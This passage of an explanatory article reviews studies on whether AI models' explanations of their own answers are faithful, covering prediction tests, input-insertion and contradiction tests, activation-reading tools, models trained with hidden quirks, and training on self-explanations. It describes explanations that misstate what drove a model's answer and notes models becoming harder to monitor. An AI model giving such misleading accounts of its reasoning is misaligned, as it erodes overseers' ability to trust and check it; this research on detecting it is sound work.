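If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has closed a third of the gap, and the score is 33%.

Explanations helped for every model, with average scores from 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, they raised prediction accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. The benefit varied by subject, from 43% for questions about diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. A similar study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

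Some of the remaining gap comes from inconsistency in the model's answers. A model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 78%, while the model's explanations achieved 36%, so there is still a lot of room for better explanations.

Between 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices would kill the men, and the stated principle fits only the first. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

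Mayne and colleagues took the second case from real data, so it was always realistic. But this also meant that it never included combinations missing from the data, where a shortcut is easiest to detect.

### Could an outsider have written it?

Mayne and colleagues also ran a test similar to Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. If models only offer plausible reasons, the replacement should be just as useful for predicting the original model's behaviour.

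The replacement explanations were almost as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the replacements 31.7%. The advantage of self-explanations was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families, and statistically clear in each. Self-explanations therefore seem to contain a little information about the model that another model couldn't infer, but the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

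In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and also trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The two studies used different models and addressed different questions, so they don't strictly conflict. But both suggest that an outsider could also learn most of what a model's explanation gets right.

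### Changing the input

A tester can also look for a word that changes the learner's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, using small language models they had trained to explain their answers. In one task, the model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The first sentence was about a man in a black suit, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model correctly answered that neither applied, because not all men are tall.

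The researchers then inserted "blue" before the second "suit". The model's answer changed to "contradiction", which is reasonable, since the man's suit is black. But its explanation was that a man is not a tall person, which left out "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

For each item, a program tried inserting a few words in each of four places. In 20% to 44% of items, depending on the model and the task, it found a word that changed the answer but that the explanation didn't mention. When an inserted word changed the answer, the explanation left it out 49% to 84% of the time. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only inserted words and depends on how well the program searches. An insertion might also change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the sentence.

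A model could pass this test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, which would mention every inserted word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) argues that a useful explanation has to leave out the words that made no difference. It also objects to counting only changes in the final answer. With two possible answers, that method counts an inserted word as important if it moves the probability of one answer from 49% to 51%, but not if it moves it from 1% to 49%.

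Their version measures the total shift in the model's probabilities:

shift = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of |probability after − probability before|

In the two examples above, the shifts are 0.02 and 0.48. The score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. It is 0 if explanations mention important and unimportant words equally often, and it can't exceed 1.

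The two versions of the test can give opposite impressions. On the original test, explanations from Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, did best on a set of common-sense questions, where they omitted an answer-changing word 24% of the time. But the correlation there was only 0.08, because the explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question. On the task about pairs of sentences, they omitted such a word 29% of the time, but the correlation was 0.41.

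Neither version measures how the explanation uses the word. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a model had to decide whether some horses were scrawny. After the researchers described the horses as "joyous", the model explained that they were joyous and therefore not scrawny. The word had greatly changed the model's probabilities, so mentioning it was faithful by the test's standard, although the reasoning is poor.

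Atanasova and colleagues also built new questions from the explanations. In one example, a model had to determine whether a description of people talking outside a building implied that they were having a chat before going in. It answered no, with the explanation that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. The researchers then gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and it answered that the first implied the second. If the explanation were faithful, the reasons in it should have led to the same answer on their own. On a task about which of two sentences violates common sense, 23% to 40% of explanations failed this test.

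All these tests start from an explanation and look for changes that would refute it, whereas Karvonen and colleagues start from a puzzling answer. For instance, when given a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), Gemma-3-27B answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" suggest a range, so one hypothesis was that they caused the error. The model made the error in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 after an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

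This is strong evidence that the names mattered. Each investigation runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs one or two dollars. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues treat the experiments' outcomes as established but not the explanations that summarise them, because an explanation can miss other causes of the same behaviour.

### Searching for contradictions

A model may explain one answer by saying that there is a dog in a picture, and explain another by saying that there is no dog in the same picture. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, points out that we can't tell what went wrong in such a case. One of the explanations may misdescribe how the model reached its answer, or both may be faithful because the model detected the dog the first time and missed it the second.

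Camburu developed a way to search for such contradictions and tried it on a small network that compared pairs of sentences. A program took one of the network's explanations, such as "Snowboarding is done outside", and wrote statements that contradicted it, for example by using stock phrases to add or remove a "not". A second network, trained to produce sentences from explanations, then wrote a new sentence that might lead the first network to give the contradictory explanation, and the program checked whether it did. When the new sentence was "The guy is outside", the first network explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

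Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. This is a minimum, because the program accepted only exact matches with the statements it had generated. Camburu checked 100 of the new sentences by hand and judged 82 to be realistic.

In this network, the part that chose the answer received only the explanation, so the explanation affected the answer. That makes a faulty process a more likely cause than it would be for a model that produces its explanation after answering. But the answering part may have relied more on typical wording, such as "just because", than on the reasons given.

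Finding no contradictions in a learner's explanations would be weak evidence that they describe the rule it follows. For example, a learner that sorts by colour but always says "it has four equal sides" never contradicts itself.

### Using the description as an instruction

A model can repeat definitions that people wrote, so one way to test its explanations is to ask about a word nobody has defined. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught invented words to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. They added each word to its vocabulary and trained the model on requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", paired with answers that shared a quality, such as being a single sentence long. The training changed only the numbers that represent the new word.

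The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, although its training had included no descriptions of it. For a word that stood for wrong answers, it said that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check a description, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the difference between ordinary answers and the training examples that the description reproduces:

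score = (result with description − ordinary result) / (result in training examples − ordinary result)

Ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a description that brought the average down to 22 sentences would score about 50%. Scores above 100% mean that the answers moved further from ordinary answers than the training examples did. The table compares the new words with two kinds of description. The long descriptions combine the model's replies to 12 questions.

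| What the new word stood for | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions therefore worked nearly as well as the words themselves, except for the frequent use of "like". Single synonyms worked much worse.

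Some descriptions that a human grader would mark wrong passed anyway. In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as one synonym for its single-sentence word. Asking it for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. The word had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, reducing its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. This is an unusually clear example of an explanation that is implausible to people but informative about the model.

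A good score shows that the description and the word have similar effects on whatever the researchers measured. It doesn't show that they work the same way inside the model, or that the answers are alike in other respects. For example, the description for wrong answers was an instruction to produce random words or strings of characters. These are wrong, but a person asked for a wrong answer would be more likely to say that Paris is in Spain.

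Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the long descriptions from the model's replies, so they also weren't purely the model's own work. For the word about "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have relied on how often the replies used "like", which an outsider could also have noticed, rather than on the model's explanation of the word.

### Looking inside the model

The tests so far examine only the learner's answers to questions. If the learner is a neural network, researchers can also read and change its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. This could become more important because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

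Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this approach to check whether a network performs a computation that its task requires. They trained two copies of a small network to turn English requests into database queries. A request might mention a "url" when the database calls that column "website", so the reliable method is to look up the name in the database's list of columns. One copy saw this list during training and the other never did. Without the list, the second copy still got 93.5% of the column names right on new requests by exploiting patterns in the training data.

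If a network explained its answer by saying "I looked up the name in the list", the researchers' check would be a way to test that claim. An example passes if it meets three conditions:

1. Changing the relevant name in the list changes how strongly the network prefers the correct name over the alternative.
2. Copying the network's activations for the original name into its run on the altered list undoes at least 90% of that change.
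3. This works at the layer of the network where it works most often for other examples.

The copy trained with the list passed on 76 of 100 examples, and the copy trained without it passed on 59. As Habibi and colleagues stress, this gap is larger than the difference in accuracy. But the check is hard to rely on, because a network that hasn't learned the method still passes 59% of the time. If one of the two copies were picked at random and passed on one example, the chance that it was the copy trained with the list would rise only from 50% to 56%. The check may be this weak partly because its first condition accepts a change in either direction.

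Removing the list distinguished the two copies far better. Without it, the copy trained with the list fell from 94% fully correct queries to none, while the other got 72% right. Looking inside a network can show where a computation happens, but it isn't necessarily more revealing than changing the input.

Other researchers try to turn activations directly into words. In a natural-language autoencoder, one network describes an activation and a second network tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model score such descriptions for three qualities, showing it different material for each. The results below are for four publicly released tools.

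| Quality | What the judge sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The description and a question | 79–86% correct on properties of the text, such as its topic; 97–99% correct when picking the text's true continuation from ten |
| Support | The description and the text the model was reading | 76–93% of claims unsupported or contradicted |
| Writing | The description only | 1.8 to 2.5 defects per description |

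So the descriptions were useful even though most of their claims had no basis in the text. In one case, a model had read that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but the names it gave, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, were all wrong. A reader could still use it to answer a question about the text's topic correctly.

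In the researchers' training runs, the number of unsupported claims tended to rise as the reconstructions improved. A different training signal reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61% for one model, Gemma-3-12B, with little change in usefulness. However, the support score compares a description with the text, not with the model's computation, and Lek and colleagues don't present it as a measure of faithfulness. A claim that the text supports may have played no part in the model's answer, and an unsupported claim could in principle reflect something the model wrongly inferred.

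Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools like these help predict what a model will do. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with a model and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect a particular behaviour. In some conditions, Claude could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including a natural-language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. They didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and the result held after the researchers tried hard to find better ways of using the tools.

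The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Such a quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so it is easy to notice. With ordinary behaviour, such as the mistake about randomNum, the cause is already in the prompt. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. When a change to the prompt affected the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one thing caused another in only 0.6% of cases.

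## Does asking for explanations, or training on them, change what they show?

Asking for an explanation can change the learner, though testers who compare a learner's explanations with its answers usually assume it doesn't. A student who has to say why a figure is a square may look closely at its sides for the first time, and may then start sorting by shape instead of colour. The explanation would then describe how the student sorts from that point on, but not how the student reached earlier answers.

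Rewarding explanations makes a good explanation weaker evidence that a student has learned the concept. If a teacher gives marks for writing "four equal sides and four right angles", students will learn the phrase, and some will go on sorting shapes by colour.

### Students who explained as they read

Psychologists have often found that students learn more when they explain new material to themselves, a result called the self-explanation effect. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) tested this effect with 24 eighth-graders, who read 101 sentences about the heart and blood vessels from a biology textbook. Fourteen explained each sentence aloud after reading it, and at 22 points the experimenter also asked them what some part of the system was for. The other ten read the passage twice without being asked to explain it.

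The students who explained improved by 32 percentage points from a test before the reading to one after it, while the others improved by 22. On the harder half of the questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One of these questions asked why a hole in the septum, the wall that divides the heart, would make oxygen distribution less efficient. The passage said that the septum divides the heart but not what the division is for.

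While explaining a text, one student said that the septum is like a wall that keeps the blood from getting mixed up. She inferred this herself, since it wasn't stated in the text. Chi and colleagues distinguish this kind of explaining from thinking aloud while solving a problem, which is only supposed to display thoughts the person would have anyway. Explaining adds new inferences, so it changes how the student processes the material.

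They also compared the four students who explained most with four who explained much less. The first group averaged 87 explanations each, 61 of them correct, and the second group averaged 29, 14 of them correct. The students who explained most therefore also made more mistakes, about 26 each against 15. Yet all four finished with a correct picture of how blood circulates, which many of the other students did not. Grading students down for each wrong statement would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

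This comparison doesn't show that explaining caused the difference, because good students may simply explain more. A 1989 physics study has the same limitation. Its four more successful students gave 15.3 explanations per worked example, and the other four gave 2.8. The comparison between the prompted and unprompted students is better evidence, and the prompted students' advantage remained after adjustment for scores on a standard achievement test. But the prompted students spent an average of two hours and five minutes on the passage, and the others one hour and six minutes, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. The questions about what each part was for may also have pointed students towards what would be on the test.

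### Explaining doesn't always help

The effect of asking for explanations depends on what the learner has to explain. In a 1995 study by Robert Siegler, five-year-olds learned more when they explained why a correct answer was correct than when they explained their own answers. Those who explained their own answers did no better than children who only heard whether they were right. That is mildly reassuring for testers, who normally ask learners about their own answers. But Deanna Kuhn and Jared Katz found in 2009 that middle-school students who explained their own predictions, which were often wrong, later did worse at basing their claims on evidence. Defending an idea may have kept their attention on it. A learner with a shortcut might similarly become more attached to it.

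Explaining also seems to push people towards general rules. In a 2013 study, adults who had to explain why items belonged to a category were more likely to overlook exceptions. When Ruth Wylie and colleagues asked adults learning English to explain correct examples of grammar, they got better at stating the rules but no better at applying them.

### An economics exam with and without explanations

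In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested whether asking AI models for an explanation changes what they do. The exam had 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. A second version of each problem added a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but made no difference to the answer. Akimitsu presented both versions with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation."

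Thirty-eight models answered each of the four versions of every problem five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded them, and a second AI judge agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. In the table, "correct reasoning" means the reasoning matched a worked solution, and "coherent" means the final answer followed from whatever reasoning the model wrote.

| Misleading passage | Explanation requested | Correct answer | Explanation given | Correct reasoning | Coherent |
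|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 55.2% | 61.2% | – | – |
| No | Yes | 62.2% | 93.2% | 57.9% | 85.9% |
| Yes | No | 43.6% | 55.3% | – | – |
| Yes | Yes | 49.1% | 92.4% | 45.9% | 84.6% |

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 7.0 points without the misleading passage and 5.5 points with it. These gains understate the effect of explaining because models often explained without being asked; the request increased the share of responses containing an explanation from 58.3% to 92.8%. If the request helped only by making explanations more common, then explaining raised accuracy by about 18 points (the average gain of 6.2 points divided by 0.345). This estimate is rough because the request may also have made models that would have explained anyway write more. For the five models with no separate reasoning mode, the request roughly doubled response length.

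Explaining seems to have improved the students' competence. Asking the models to explain improved their performance only on that one problem, because each response came from a separate query and they learned nothing they could use later. A tester should still avoid comparing a model's score on an exam that asks for explanations with its score on one that doesn't.

Coherence was a poor guide to whether the reasoning was right. Without the misleading passage, 85.9% of the responses to the request were coherent but only 57.9% had correct reasoning, so at least 28% were coherent and wrong. With the passage, at least 38.7% were coherent and wrong, which is almost half of the coherent responses. The passage lowered the rate of correct reasoning by 12 points but hardly affected coherence, so a reader who checks only whether the conclusion follows will miss most of the decline.

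Asking for an explanation didn't protect the models from the passage either. If writing out the steps had helped them notice that it was irrelevant, asking should have helped more when the passage was present than when it was absent. It helped slightly less, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A model that reached the answer by an unusual but valid route may have lost the mark for reasoning, which is a familiar weakness of this kind of grading. We also can't tell from the experiment whether asking for an explanation improved the reasoning as well as the answers. Akimitsu left those cells of the table blank because the models that explained without being asked may not be typical. The same difficulty arises outside economics and AI, because someone usually has to ask for a learner's explanation before grading it.

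### Training a model to name what mattered

Training a model on explanations changes it more permanently than asking for them does. In the ArticulateRules experiments, training GPT-3 on correct explanations of some rules hardly helped it explain others. More recent studies train models on explanations derived from the models' own behaviour.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with two sizes of Tulu-2, a model from 2023. One task was to decide whether a tweet was positive or negative. To find out which word mattered most, they blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the model's answer:

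influence of a word = P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | text without the word)

In "I hate waking up early", the word that most influences a model's answer might be "hate". The researchers trained models to explain their answers in one of three ways: naming the most influential word, blanking it out, or changing it so that the model's own answer would reverse. An explanation passed the test if making the edit changed the model's answer. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on the correct answers to the task, without explanations. The table gives the pass rates for the larger model on tweets.

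| Format | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| Change it | 30.3% | 27.0% | 59.5% |

Training on explanations raised the pass rate in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and format. Often no single word can change the answer, which limits how high the pass rate can go. For the smaller model, even the words the researchers picked by measurement passed only 34.2% of the time on tweets. After training, that model's own choices passed 30.0% of the time, which is probably close to the best it could do.

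Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks and formats. Training the larger model to name the important word in tweets raised its pass rate by 7.2 points on a task about pairs of sentences and by 4.4 points on news headlines. The model also got better at the other two formats on tweets. But training in those two formats didn't reliably carry over to new tasks.

It's less clear that the models learned anything about themselves. Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had just picked up tricks that suit the test. They noticed that a model trained on tweets often named words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets, but named "Iraq" and "Google" when it sorted news headlines, which suggests that it wasn't following one fixed habit. But a person who had never seen the model would probably pick the same words, because they are the ones that usually matter. The study didn't compare the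 model's answers with an outsider's, so we can't tell from it whether the model was reporting on itself or giving the answer anyone would expect.

The training also changed the behaviour the models were explaining. After the larger model was trained to name important words, its accuracy on news headlines fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. The pass rates before and after training therefore come from two models that sort headlines quite differently.

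### Can another model learn the same explanations?

One way to test for self-knowledge is to give another model the same training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a target model fixed and trained several explainers to describe it. One explainer started as a copy of the target, and others started as different models.

In one task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and what the answer would be. The table shows how often explainers got both parts right.

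| Target | Copy of the target | Other model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The other model in each row is the target of the other row. An outsider could acquire most of the skill, as with the swapped explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study. Both copies still had an advantage, which was 25 points for Qwen. A copy could get this advantage by working out its own answer to the question without the hint and reporting that. This would be a real but narrow use of its own behaviour.

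Another task was to describe what kind of text, such as "city names", activates a given direction inside Llama-3.1-8B. The trained copy scored 76 out of 100, two close relatives of the target scored 77, and a model from another family scored 70. Having similar internals seems to have helped, whether or not the explainer was the same model.

An AI judge produced these scores by comparing each description with a reference label, which itself came from an automated process. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 descriptions that had received a zero and looked for the cause:

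| Cause of the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference label was wrong or ambiguous | 43.5% |
| The explainer plainly made a mistake | 27% |
| The direction was active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The judge made a mistake | 11% |

In one case, the direction was active on phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the reference label was about technical terms in computing. So the scores probably understate how good the descriptions were, though the 27% needs careful interpretation. Li and colleagues also count the rarely active directions as explainer errors, which brings the total to about 45%. They reviewed only the descriptions that scored zero, and some high scores may have gone to descriptions that repeated a mistake in the label.

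This matters for training as well as grading, because the explainer learned from labels of the same kind. If the labels have systematic errors, a model can raise its score by learning to reproduce them. A second measure gives some reassurance. It checks how well a description predicts where the direction is active, without comparing it to the label. On this measure, the explainer scored 45.1, slightly above the 43.3 for the reference labels themselves.

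### When the behaviour changes but the training data doesn't

Because the target stayed fixed, these explainers were describing a slightly different model from the one they had become. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an explainer and the model it describes diverge.

The training explanations were based on records of how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a hint. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training explanation then says that removing the hint would change the answer to B. But training shifts the model's behaviour a little, so the trained model may now answer B either way. If it has only learned the expected explanation, it will still say that removing the hint would change its answer, whereas if it is tracking its own behaviour, it will say that the answer would stay at B.

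In cases like this, where the old records and the new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. In two other settings, they did so 82% of the time for moral judgments of stories from Reddit and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request. The explanation data stayed the same throughout.

This result depended on a second part of the training, which kept the model's answers close to the original ones. When a model was trained on the same explanations without that part, its behaviour drifted further and the result reversed, so that it described its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. It had learned to recite the explanations rather than follow its own behaviour, so training improved the words while they stopped fitting the learner.

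Guo and colleagues ruled out some simpler accounts. The new behaviour might have been easier to describe, so they trained a fresh copy of the original model to describe it. The copy's explanations matched the behaviour 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the model that had the behaviour. They also replaced all the training explanations with ones derived from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the examples. The trained Qwen model got worse at explaining, but its explanations still fitted its own behaviour (69%) better than either original model's.

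In the trained model, changing the activations in ways that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the second part and 0.20 in the original model. So the answer and the explanation seem to have come to rely on some of the same computation.

The most convincing test used made-up questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" gives to a certain crystal. Nobody has written down the usual reasons for answers to such questions, so the model can't have picked them up from human text. During the same training, one model also learned answers to these questions but saw no explanations for them. It then correctly described how the hint affected its answers to 90.5% of these questions, and to 79.8% of new made-up questions. A model that had explanation training but had never seen the made-up questions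 could describe those answers only at chance.

These are good grounds for thinking that trained explanations can track a learner, but only for a restricted kind of explanation. Each model learned to fill in one sentence about one kind of cue. In the refusal setting, changing the user's stated role almost never turned an answer into a refusal, and the model never learned to report those rare cases. Guo and colleagues also say they can't fully explain when the effect appears. They think it depends on the explanations staying close to the model's current behaviour, yet faster training increased both the drift in behaviour and the effect.

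All three studies took their training data from measurements of a model's behavior or internal activity, and none rewarded a model for explanations that people found convincing. The results may not carry over to training on people's approval, since Chen and colleagues found almost no link between how convincing explanations were and how predictive they were.

Even a perfect score on the hint task wouldn't show that the model understands the questions, because the model explains what its answer would be without the hint, but not why it would give that answer.
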